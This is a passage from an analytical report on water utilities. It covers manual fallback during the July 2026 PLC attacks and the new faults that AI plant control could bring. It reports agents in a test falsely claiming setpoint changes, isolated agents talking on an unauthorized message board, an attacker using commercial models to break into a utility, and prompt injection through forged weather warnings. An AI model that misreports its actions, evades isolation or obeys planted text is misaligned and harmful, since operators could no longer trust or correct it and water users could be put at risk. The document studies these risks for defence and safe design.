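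Simulators let operators practise failures that nobody would cause on a live plant. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards they made fewer errors and responded faster. The group was small, but the setting is close to a treatment plant. Some utilities may already own most of a simulator, because developers often test a control AI on a virtual copy of the plant before using it on the real one. Instructors would need to keep inventing new faults, since Casner and colleagues detected no benefit for pilots who had rehearsed a few familiar ones.

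Running the real plant by hand has less evidence behind it, although it is the remedy Bainbridge preferred. The pilots' results suggest that the AI's recommendations should be off the screen during these sessions. Casner and colleagues thought that moving the controls by hand while following the computer's prompts probably did too little to keep pilots' instrument reading sharp. Likewise, an operator who sets the pumps by hand to the dose the AI recommends gets little practice at working out the dose, which is the difficult part. If three people are on duty, each would lead about one hand-run hour in three, or nearly 60 a year. Operators would still need the simulator to practise handling storms.

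The cheapest remedy is for operators to choose a dose before they see the AI's. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests designing tools that encourage a first attempt before they help, but its researchers didn't test this. The habit would also leave a record that a manager could check without waiting for an emergency. If the gap between an operator's doses and the AI's grew over a year, and laboratory tests kept favouring the AI, the operator would probably be losing skill. Choosing doses would not keep anyone in practice at running the equipment, so operators would also need to run the plant by hand sometimes.

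AI tutors have done well in small medical trials. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 trainee radiologists, in which those who learned with computer assistance scored 52, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a randomised trial with 45 first-year trainee doctors. Those who used the chatbot and spent an hour a week with a physician who corrected its answers did better than those who used the chatbot alone. The weekly hour replaced an hour of private study, so the trainees spent no extra time.

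Reading a scan is more like interpreting a plant's trends than working its valves, so these results support using AI tutors for the part of the job that operators forget fastest. They also make it less likely that an AI could train a good crew after the last experts had left, a possibility raised in the earlier discussion of dependence. A utility would do better to start using an AI tutor while it still has staff who can tell when it is wrong.

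Small towns can afford all of this by sharing a crew. Five standby operators covering 20 similar villages could each have the monthly practice and the two simulator days for about $3,200 a year in wages for the whole crew, or 16 cents per resident if each village had 1,000 people. The simulator would cost more than the wages, and so would the travel, because the crew would also have to practise at the villages' own plants to find the valves that no longer match the drawings.

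## What happens when water systems have to be run by hand

In the last week of July 2026, hackers tampered with the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that switch pumps and valves in dozens of American towns, and staff had to keep the water running by other means. The plants ran on conventional automation, and nobody has reported an AI in charge of any of them, but a town whose AI failed could face much the same problem. Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, couldn't recall attackers ever hitting so many targets at once in a way that affected operations, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

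### The attacks of July 2026

The attackers reached more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July. The best-known case is Braham, a town of about 1,700 people some 70 miles north of Minneapolis. On Monday morning an operator noticed that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. At 9:34 the city announced that the plant was offline for an unknown reason and asked residents to use less water. For a time the town had only the water in its tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). The plant was back just under two hours after the announcement (CBS News, *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*). The attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the plant, but had not damaged the equipment or the water.

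WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the Braham outage to 13 July, which is almost certainly a mistake. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) covered the outage on the day it happened, Monday 27 July, and the city of Maple Plain dated its own incident to that morning.

Accounts also differ on how Braham recovered. McLaughlin reports that workers took manual control of the pump. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reports that staff restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. Both may be true, since a crew could have run the pump by hand while someone reloaded the controller's program.

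The attackers' method was crude. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an FBI and EPA alert dated 30 July, reports that they found PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet, mainly two Rockwell models. They changed each device's network address and set a new password, so staff could no longer see what the equipment was doing or, in some cases, control it. Many of the devices had weak passwords or none, and guessing a factory password takes little skill, with or without AI. Outside contractors had set up several of the victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers use the same method on one customer after another.

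Most towns managed well. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost communication with two water towers and several lift stations, the pumps that raise sewage out of low ground. Its crews used manual procedures until the links came back on Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automatic controls but kept service going under contingency plans. Maple Plain still declared a local emergency and ended it two days later (City of Maple Plain (2026) announced the decision on 29 July).

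Other places did worse. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night, and the water authority told some customers to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let dirty groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA also reported boil-water notices and utilities that had to run their systems by hand for sustained periods, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*.

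The counts of affected states differ because the number grew as reports came in. The FBI counted at least seven on 30 July. By 4 August, ABC News had counted at least 12, and *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (CBS News, 2026) gave the same number from its own sources. *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (Greig, 2026) still used that number in September, so "at least 12" is the more reliable figure. *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and sewage systems that hackers targeted in July. That total covers the whole month, so some of the systems may not belong to the late-July wave.

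FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that the state counted a system as "impacted" if investigators found malicious activity there, whether or not anyone lost water.

Iran was probably behind the July wave of attacks. The United States had been at war with it since February. Days before the wave, CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for earlier attacks on the same kind of device. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reported on 10 August that US intelligence agencies were confident that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, was behind the campaign. The agencies had not formally blamed the Corps, partly because they were still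 debating which group within it was responsible. One source said officials may also have been reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Minnesota.

In September the State Department offered $10 million for information on Amir Yaryab, who it says leads the Corps' cyber command. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in November that Iranian state hackers had been targeting water and other sectors since the war began, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). His testimony, as reported, did not blame them for the July attacks, so the government still seems not to have made a formal accusation.

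### Hours of water against hours of driving

A town can manage without its water plant for as long as its stored water lasts. Braham's tower typically holds about two days of water, CBS News reported. The city's outage lasted only about two hours.

The margin is often smaller than that. A tower that is half full on a hot day, when people use one and a half times as much water as usual, holds 16 hours of water instead of 48. The tower also starts draining when the pump stops, which may be long before anybody knows. An attacker who cuts the link to a remote screen may cut off the alarm too. If the pump stops at 2 a.m., the operator arrives at 8, and it takes an hour to find the cause and two more to restart the plant, the outage lasts nine hours, still well within the 16.

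Earlier sections put forward a shared standby crew as the best hope for villages that can't afford their own operators. A coordinated attack would strain that crew because many villages would need it at once. Suppose five operators cover 20 villages, and all 20 pumps stop at 2 a.m. but nobody notices until 8. Each operator has four villages to visit. If every visit takes an hour's drive and two hours' work, the operator finishes the first village nine hours after the pumps stopped and the others after 12, 15 and 18 hours. With 16 hours of water in each tower, five villages run dry for about two hours, and the crew then has to flush and test their pipes.

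With full towers and ordinary use, all 20 villages would have had a day or more to spare, so the shared crew depends heavily on storage. The crew also needs plants that are alike, and those tend to have the same security holes. A crew that looked after 20 identical units from one contractor would usually be efficient, but not on a day like 27 July.

A cheap precaution would be to give someone in each village a key and one simple task, such as switching the well pump from automatic to manual. That person wouldn't have to be an operator. The chlorine feed would be wired to run whenever the pump does. Five villages in the example would then have water until the crew arrived.

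Crews have less time with sewage. Plymouth's lift stations lost communications, but their pumps presumably kept starting and stopping on local switches, since the city reported normal operation. If the attackers had stopped the pumps, crews might have had an hour or less at some stations before sewage backed up. The sewage works in the earlier example could stop for six hours at most, so a crew that took 18 hours to visit all its plants would be far too late.

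### Minot, three suburbs and Ukraine

On 14 March 2026, ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until its owner pays, disabled the SCADA system at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours while they removed the infected system. The plant supplies about 80,000 people, and the attack did not affect the supply or quality of their water. Minot needed more than two weeks to get a new server running.

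The operators' main task seems to have been reading the values that SCADA normally displays. A plant's PLCs can keep controlling levels and doses when SCADA fails, so the staff at Minot may have needed to know what the readings should be, but not how to work every pump. The manual work also lasted only sixteen hours, or two ordinary shifts, which tired people can manage once. If Minot had needed someone reading gauges for the whole two weeks, each position on the round would have required 336 hours of work, or more than eight working weeks.

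A fault can cause the same trouble as an attack. In 2025 a computer fault that better passwords wouldn't have prevented led to a boil-water notice in three suburbs of Minneapolis. Staff facing a dead pump can't tell at first whether a fault or an attack stopped it, and Braham's first announcement gave no cause for its outage. Manual fallback is useful partly because staff can start using it before anyone knows what went wrong.

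The power cut in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 is the classic case of recovery by hand. Hackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect lines, at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also disabled devices that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls so customers couldn't get through. Many, including McLaughlin, attribute the attack to Russia. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours. The companies then worked for months with damaged control systems.

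Closing a breaker is physically easy, but workers had to know which breakers to close and in what order while colleagues at other sites were reconnecting lines to the same network. If Bochman is right that the American electricity industry can no longer run by hand, an American company might have taken longer to reconnect its lines.

Electricity customers have no stored supply like a water tower. Ukrainian customers had no power while crews were driving, whereas Braham's residents kept their water while the crew worked. Plymouth's and Minot's staff had more to do, but they never lost the supply. Comparing recovery times alone would miss this difference, because a slow crew with a full tower can serve a town better than a fast crew with no storage.

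### Cutting a plant off from the outside

CISA's CI Fortify guidance covers isolating vital systems. For a waterworks, that means disconnecting the plant's controllers from the internet, the office network and suppliers' remote links. An isolated plant does not have to run by hand, because its controllers can maintain the chlorine residual and tank level without an outside connection.

A plant that is cut off from outside networks loses its remote support. Operators at home can no longer see readings or receive night alarms, and contractors can't log in to repair programs. The plant also loses access to any AI model that runs on a supplier's servers, though K-water's planned assistant could keep working because it won't need the internet. With no remote access, somebody has to be on site to monitor and adjust the plant, even if the controllers still work. If a PLC then fails, that person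 has to take over by hand without outside help.

The FBI and EPA's July alert tells utilities to practise and maintain the ability to run their systems manually, and to routinely test their backups, standby systems and "islanding capabilities", meaning their ability to keep operating while cut off. It also recommends a free precaution. Many PLCs have a physical key switch, and turning it to the "run" position blocks anyone from changing the program remotely. Staff should check the program first, since the switch would also lock in any change an attacker had already made.

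The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) describes the small town of Braham a week after a cyberattack, with its water plant disconnected from the internet and its two public works employees running it manually. The mayor, Nate George, said nobody could change the treatment without being inside the plant. Hiring another employee or buying new security technology would strain the town's budget.

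Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, has never connected its water system to the internet, although several people have advised it to. The July attacks had little effect on it. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he has kept remote technology out of his sewage system because securing that technology would take too much time, money and expertise.

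Remote links also let a few people look after many plants. The Dutch utilities that leave their plants unstaffed at night depend on them, and so would a crew shared between villages. A utility that cut every remote link would need people at every site again, which villages can't afford. A partial solution is a one-way link, a device that physically lets readings out of the plant but lets no commands in. The crew could still watch 20 villages but would have to drive to any that needed a change. Private networks and guarded gateways, which the FBI and EPA recommend, would let the crew keep some remote control, but with more risk than a one-way link.

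### How many people a manual post takes

Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people, as in the earlier examples. If each person is away six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the number rises to about 4.7, so in practice a utility would need five.

Braham has two operators. To staff a post around the clock, each would have to work 84 hours a week, which they might manage for a few days but not for a month. Presumably they don't have to, because the town has a water tower. A plant that can produce three times the town's average daily use needs to run only eight hours a day, and the tower supplies the town the rest of the time. Someone must then be there 56 hours a week, which is 1.4 full-time jobs. A plant that can produce only twice the average use must run 12 hours a day and needs 2.1 people. Storage and spare capacity can therefore cut the staff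 needed for hand operation by about two thirds, as long as the plant can safely stop each night.

A sewage works can't stop each night, so it can't reduce its staffing that way. If running the South Platte works in Colorado by hand took six people on each shift, twice the usual number, the utility would need 25 operators working normal hours. Its 15 operators could fill five of the six posts around the clock by working 60 hours a week, which might be enough for a fortnight. If the utility had cut ten operators to save money, the remaining five couldn't fill even two posts at 60 hours a week.

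Utilities in trouble usually borrow staff from their neighbours. When more than 30 Minnesota systems were attacked in two days, a neighbour could easily have needed its own staff. Software could fail at every plant in a region on the same night, and the region would have no more people than usual to run the plants by hand.

### Putting a value on the fallback

A utility can estimate what its fallback is worth each year by multiplying three numbers:

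*value = F × p × L*

The ability to run a water system by hand is worth *F* × *p* × *L* a year, where *F* is the average number of control system failures a year, *p* is the chance that staff then restore service by hand, and *L* is the loss they avoid by doing so. All figures that follow are invented unless noted. If a town of 1,700 loses its control system once in 20 years (*F* = 0.05), its staff restore service four times in five (*p* = 0.8), and doing so avoids two days without water at $100 per resident per day (*L* = $340,000), that ability is worth $13,600 a year.

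That sum credits the staff with every recovery, including those a smaller crew would have managed anyway. If the question is whether training or extra operators are worth their cost, *p* should be only the improvement they bring. The table uses an improvement of 0.4 and compares a small town with a city of 100,000.

| | Town of 1,700 | City of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from two days without water | $340,000 | $20 million |
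| Yearly value if controls fail once in 20 years | $6,800 | $400,000 |
| Yearly value if controls fail once in 500 years | $272 | $16,000 |
| Yearly cost of the extra skill or staff, from the earlier examples | $160 in wages for practice, as one of 20 places sharing a crew | $600,000 to keep ten more operators |

Paying operators to practise is worthwhile in the small town even if failures are very rare, though travel and a simulator would add to the cost. Employing ten extra operators in the city isn't worth the wages on either assumption, but it would be if failures came once in ten years or if the loss were twice as large. People who want to keep large crews need an argument about *F* or *L*, but they seldom offer one.

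The July attacks give a rough idea of *F*. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems, about one for every 500 of the nearly 50,000 US community water systems. In a year with one such month, the average system's chance of being targeted would be about 0.002. Most of the targeted systems kept their service, and Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told PBS that the attackers had taken disruptive action in only a very small number of cases (Landers and Hudgins, *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*). On these numbers, attacks like July's do not justify much spending by themselves.

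Some utilities differ widely from the average, though. A utility whose PLC sits on the open internet with a factory password has a much higher *F* than Cedar Rapids, but can lower it in an afternoon by changing the password and disconnecting the device. Ordinary faults like the one in the Minneapolis suburbs also add to *F*, and strong passwords don't prevent them. A longer war or a better attacker would raise *F* too. *L* rises when a whole region fails together, because the tankers and spare crews that would normally help are busy.

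The formula overstates the value of a fallback in two ways. If the tower would have lasted until a contractor could reload the program, restarting the pump by hand spared the town some worry but prevented no loss of water, and *L* is close to zero. People working by hand also make mistakes that the controller wouldn't have made. A utility should subtract the harm they cause, as in the earlier calculation about standby operators who override an AI that was right.

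### Was it skill, or were the plants simple?

The July cyberattacks give some support to advocates of manual skill. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control, and that nine Michigan systems also kept their service safe. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly a victim was affected. At Braham, an operator noticed that a pump had stopped working, and a crew of two who knew the plant had it running again that morning.

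The same alert also supports the other reading. The remaining factors on the list all concern the equipment: which model of PLC the utility had, what it supported, and whether it controlled machines or only monitored them. Plymouth had a communications problem. Braham draws its water from a well, which is about the easiest kind of source to treat, and the water in its tower would have lasted even if the crew had taken ten times as long. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had to choose a coagulant dose for muddy river water, the skill that evidence from pilots suggests would fade first.

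Clayton County doesn't fit either reading neatly. The utility had staff, but people in part of its area still had to boil their water. Even skilled staff can't prevent a loss of pressure that happens before they reach the pump.

To separate the two readings, investigators would need to know how many hours of water each of the 100 or more systems had in storage, how many staff it had, when it was last run by hand and how long it took to recover. If skill mattered most, utilities that had practised would have recovered faster than similar ones that hadn't. Nobody has published this data. The known cases come mainly from the cities' own announcements, which are more likely to praise the crew than to mention that switching to manual operation took no special skill.

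On present evidence, the second reading explains more of what happened in July. In most places, hand switches, stored water and a person nearby who knew where the switches were seem to have been enough. That is less than a crew of fully practised operators, so it leaves room for a version of AI control. An AI running outside the plant's network could tell a street worker over the phone which switch to turn and which gauge to watch. An AI that acted only through the PLCs would have been locked out like everyone else. Under full AI control, Braham would have had to wait for a contractor while its tower drained.

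The attackers could have done something harder to recover from. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) cites a CISA advisory that describes Iranian hackers altering a PLC's program so that a plant could become unsafe while its operators saw normal displays. The FBI and EPA report that at least one organisation hit in the July wave found changed programs, because the logic no longer matched across several of its sites. When the displays look normal, nobody tells the street worker to turn the switch. Someone has to take a sample, see that it disagrees with the screen and decide to believe the sample. That last step went wrong at Glassford.

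A utility could find out which interpretation fits its own plant with a cheap trial. On a quiet day, with the tower full and the interlocks on, it could ask an employee who has never worked at the plant to restart the pump using only the written procedure and a phone. If that person succeeds in much less time than the tower's water would last, the plant is simple enough to handle that failure without regular practice. The operators could then use their practice time on failures that the screen doesn't show.

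## Faults and attacks that AI control could add

The hackers who hit American water systems in July 2026 got in through weak passwords and controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. A plant run by AI would still have those weaknesses until somebody fixed them, and it could also fail in some new ways.

### When the water changes

Model drift is the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. Plants that draw from rivers are especially exposed to it. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a year at a Canadian drinking-water plant. In winter the river runs clear and cold under the ice. The spring thaw brings mud and organic matter, and heavy rain and mountain snowmelt bring more in early summer. The sensors also get dirty over a period of weeks, and their readings change when operators clean them.

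Janjua and colleagues trained neural networks on November data to predict the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the filter, then tested them on the first week of December. All the predictions were far off at first. The networks that kept learning soon became accurate, but the frozen ones, which had stopped learning, did not. A frozen network had predicted well in an easier test, on the day right after four days of training.

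In *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis*, Es Sellami, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured drift over a longer period at a full-scale plant that forces water through fine membranes. Their models predicted the treated water's flow and its conductivity, which indicates how much salt remains. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the results for a random forest, a common type of model.

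| Records used for the test | Flow: R² | Flow: typical error (m³/h) | Conductivity: R² | Conductivity: typical error (µS/cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of 2022–23 | 0.88 | 8.5 | 0.83 | 63 |
| The last fifth of 2022–23 by date | 0.04 | 8.2 | 0.12 | 86 |
| April and May 2024 | −1.17 | 11.1 | −0.92 | 219 |

In the first test, the model had trained on records from the days before and after each day it had to predict, so its score is a poor guide to how well it would predict next year. A utility should ask a supplier which kind of test produced its accuracy figure.

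The fall in R² makes the problem for flow look worse than it was, since the typical error hardly changed between the first two tests. The rise in the conductivity error is more worrying, because the plant's median conductivity was only 359. Es Sellami and colleagues could not establish the cause. They also had only 476 daily records for 2022–23 and 55 for 2024, and the 2024 records had no water temperatures.

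Conventional controllers drift too. Janjua and colleagues note that engineers tune them when a plant opens and the settings can become wrong over the years. But a chlorine loop keeps measuring the chlorine level and correcting it. Drift is more dangerous when a model sets a dose from a forecast and the result takes hours to appear, as with coagulant.

Letting the model keep learning is one remedy, but *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* warns that continuous retraining can make a model forget what it learned earlier or absorb errors from faulty sensors. A model that trained on a month of readings from the greasy chlorine sensor, which read 0.3 mg/L too low, would learn that the water uses up more chlorine than it does, and might keep overdosing after somebody cleaned the sensor.

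Drift can also be hard to notice. Engineers often watch for a rise in the model's errors, but *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) points out that errors are only loosely linked to drift. If a model is too simple to follow the data closely, its errors may not reveal a real change. Comparing the incoming readings directly with the training data avoids that problem.

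### Confident answers about unfamiliar water

A model usually gives an answer even in a situation that its training records don't cover. Most of the models at K-water's Hwaseong plant combine decision trees, and the output of such a model stops changing once a reading goes beyond the range in those records. In an invented example, if the muddiest water in the records had a turbidity of 300 NTU and needed 45 mg/L of coagulant, the model would still propose about 45 mg/L for floodwater at 900 NTU. The screen would show that figure in the same way as any other.

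A fixed dosing table also doesn't cover every condition, but an engineer can see where the table ends and attach an alarm to the last row. Engineers can put range alarms on a model's inputs too, but these would miss a new combination of individually normal readings, such as a summer level of algae in water at a winter temperature.

Language models can confidently state things that are wrong. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave four models nine tasks drawn from the records of a Korean test plant that dries air with commercial industrial equipment. Each task contained a tempting mistake. In one, it was to blame a fault for two stops that the drying unit had made under its own automatic control.

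The models avoided the main mistake in about 60% of trials when they had only the names and units of the readings, and in 80% when they had a long written description of the plant. Nearly all the improvement came in three tasks whose answers were in the description. The rate barely changed in the two diagnosis tasks whose lessons were not in it. Good documentation may therefore help an AI operator much more with known problems than with new ones.

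### Reports of things that did not happen

Joo and Kim also let language-model agents change settings on the running plant. An agent had to bring the humidity or temperature into a target band, and it succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. But in at least four runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. In one of these, it reported five changes over more than three hours without issuing a command, and it gave confirmed readings for four of them. It twice found that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant.

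With GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in what the agent had just read. With gpt-5.6-sol, a stronger closed model, the figure was 4% to 19%. An unsupported claim can still be true. Gpt-5.6-sol was also the main judge, although a second judge gave very similar scores. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that false reports will become rarer as models improve.

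An AI agent running a waterworks might falsely report at 2 a.m. that it has raised the chlorine setpoint and that the residual has recovered. An on-call operator who believed the report would go back to sleep, leaving the problem uncorrected. An agent that controlled the plant well on most nights could still cause damage this way.

A separate layer of software also refused 25 of the 61 agent commands that reached it, mostly because the agent had picked a setpoint that was off limits for that run. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could use, so this wasn't disobedience. In a different setting, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board.

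### Decisions nobody can trace

If cloudy water reaches a town and an inspector asks why the coagulant dose fell at 3 a.m., an engineer at a plant with conventional automation can open the program, find the rule and check it against the night's readings. This would be harder with a neural network, which can have far more adjustable numbers. An ordinary control loop has about three, while the network that Janjua and colleagues used to predict a single sensor's readings had 722,945.

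An engineer who has saved the model and the readings can run it again and get the same low dose, which confirms what the model did but not why. Changing the inputs one at a time might partly explain the dose, for example by showing that it depended mostly on conductivity. If the model learns continuously, the version that chose the dose may be gone by morning unless somebody has saved it.

A language model can explain its decisions, but the explanations may be as unreliable as the setpoint changes in Joo and Kim's test. CISA and its partner agencies recommend logging an AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any human user's. They call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

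Janjua and colleagues suggest putting a model's prediction inside a simple rule. For example, a plant might flush a filter whenever the model forecasts that pressure on the filter will exceed a limit. Operators could read the rule and compare each forecast with what happened, even though they couldn't see how the model made the forecast.

Human decisions can be untraceable too, as the falsified chlorine logs at Walkerton showed. An automatic record of an AI's commands would be much better evidence than those logs, provided the AI could not write or edit it.

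### Forty plants and one fault

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many units at once because they share a component, supplier or model. An AI supplier might send a faulty update to every customer on the same night. A shared model might have a flaw that stays hidden until the first thaw, when every plant on the same river depends on it.

Suppose two regions each have 40 plants, and each plant fails one day in 1,000. In one region the plants fail independently, while in the other a shared fault causes every failure, so all 40 fail together. A failed plant stays down for at least a day, and each region's repair crews can restore five plants a day.

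| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given plant fails on a given day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of plant failures a year | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| How often at least one plant fails | About every 25 days | Every 2.7 years |
| How often three or more fail on the same day | About every 285 years | Every 2.7 years |
| Days of lost service a year, all plants together | 14.6 | 66 |

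The first two rows are identical, so a town that compared only its own plant's reliability would have no reason to avoid the shared model. The difference is in how long towns wait for repairs. When all 40 plants fail together, crews restore five a day, so the last five towns wait eight days. The towns lose 180 days of service in total (40 + 35 + 30 and so on down to 5). Neighbouring towns can't help one another, since all their plants are down.

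If a shared fault caused only a tenth of each plant's failures, all 40 plants would still fail at the same time about once in 27 years. With fully independent failures, that would practically never happen.

A shared model also has the advantage that one repair can reach every plant. If the supplier could restore the previous version everywhere within an hour, the region would lose less than one day of service a year, far below the 14.6 days lost to independent failures. This works only if the supplier finds the fault quickly and the plants are still connected. A plant that had cut its outside links to keep hackers out would have to wait for someone to come and repair it.

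Conventional automation already has weaknesses that many systems share. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one common type of device played a key role in the summer's attacks on American water systems. AI would add another shared layer on top of the controllers that utilities already have in common.

### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, and stole large amounts of data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used commercial AI models for much of the technical work. Anthropic's Claude planned steps and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's models analysed the stolen data.

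The attacker got into the utility's office network in January. Claude then found a server linking that network to the plant's control systems, and identified it as an important target without being told that it was one. Claude tried to log in by guessing passwords, but every attempt failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI banned the accounts involved. The company said the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models and used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise the information collected.

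The case is good evidence that attackers now need less expertise. The attacker in this case showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any, yet had a suitable target within hours. The techniques were old. Dragos concluded in May 2026 that AI models did not yet provide new ways to attack industrial equipment. But by August, Sabin reports, US officials were warning that hackers were using an AI-generated script against the type of device involved in the attacks on water systems.

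Dragos, which sells tools for monitoring control networks, also argues that firewalls and passwords will become less effective and that utilities need such tools. But as far as anyone knows, the attack in Monterrey did not get past the login.

The attacker used AI in the intrusion, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the utility used AI to run its plants. The intrusion is therefore not evidence about how AI would perform as a plant operator. A utility that banned AI from its control room would still face attackers who use it.

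An AI operator could give attackers a new target. CISA and its partners mention prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that changes what a language model does. The agents that advised on sewer pumps in *From Rule-based to Agentic* read weather warnings from public websites, so a forged warning might lead them to recommend emptying the tanks for a storm that wasn't coming. A final check makes that design harder to fool. It tests whether each action comes at a suitable time and fits the operating knowledge that engineers supplied, and if an action fails, the pumps follow their ordinary rules.

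### What AI could catch

AI could also detect some of these problems earlier than people do. A model that learns how chlorine use, flow and tank levels normally move together can flag readings that don't fit the pattern. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) tested a learned detector that allows for gradual changes in the water and found that it outperformed existing methods. *From chatbots to agents*, by the Dutch water research institute KWR, describes a demonstration in which AI agents monitored a pipe network for contamination and proposed how to isolate the affected part. Similar methods can flag unusual commands or logins on a control network.

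The difficulty with detecting intrusions is false alarms. The July attacks suggested that the average American system had about a 0.002 chance of being targeted each year. Suppose a detector catches every intrusion but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. A single plant would get a false alarm about every three years and a real one every 500 years, so about one alarm in 180 would be real. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A detector for faulty sensors would do better, because sensors fail far more often than hackers attack.

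Many water systems have more basic problems. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 80% of American water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene. The figure comes from a senator's press release, so it is probably rough. An old controller that still uses its factory password is dangerous whether or not AI runs the plant, and replacing the password would probably do more for a small town's safety than any decision about AI.

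### Safeguards and what they leave uncovered

The strongest safeguard is an interlock that neither the AI, a software error nor a stolen password can override, such as a float switch wired straight to a pump. The interlock needs its own sensor, because if it shares one with the AI, a fault in that sensor will make both fail. An interlock that stops the plant helps only for as long as the town can do without the plant.

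Engineers can also limit which setpoints the AI may change, how far and how fast. The software layer in Joo and Kim's test did this, and all setpoint changes during the runs went through it. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* proposes leaving the final setpoints to conventional controllers that limit how quickly a value can change and hold each value for a minimum time.

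Limits can block correct actions as well as wrong ones. In the earlier chlorine example, a cap of 30 kilograms a day, or 3 mg/L, kept a false low reading from causing a large overdose. A floor of 1.8 mg/L would similarly protect the town from a false high reading by leaving a residual of 0.5 mg/L. But suppose manure washes into the source, as it did at Walkerton, and the water uses up 3 mg/L of chlorine. An AI that correctly tried to add more would hit the cap, and no chlorine would be left in the water. The plant then needs an interlock that has its own chlorine sensor and can stop the flow to the town.

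Another option is to test each proposal before it takes effect. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a separate checker, using either formal rules or a simulation, must approve every recovery action that a language model proposes. A checker that uses a simulation can reject a plan that would overflow a tank, but not one that would fail because of a blocked pipe that the simulation doesn't include. The plant also keeps running during the check.

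Utilities could guard against common-cause failure by using different models at different plants. If four models each ran ten of the 40 plants, and each model failed independently on one day in 1,000, all 40 plants would almost never fail together, but some group of ten would fail about every eight months. The crews would restore those ten in two days, and the region would lose about 22 days of plant service a year, instead of 66 with one model at every plant.

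That assumes the four models have nothing important in common, but models from different developers can share weaknesses. In Joo and Kim's diagnosis tasks, the agents could search the plant's journal of past incidents but did so in only 4 of 80 trials, and two of the four models never did. Different models would also share sensors, PLCs and weather. Four models take more work to test than one, and a crew that looks after 20 villages would have to learn each model's quirks.

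Releasing an update to a few plants first is cheaper, but it catches only faults that show up quickly. If three plants try an update for 30 days, a fault that occurs at each plant one day in 1,000 has about a 9% chance of appearing. A fault that only a spring thaw triggers would not appear in an October trial.

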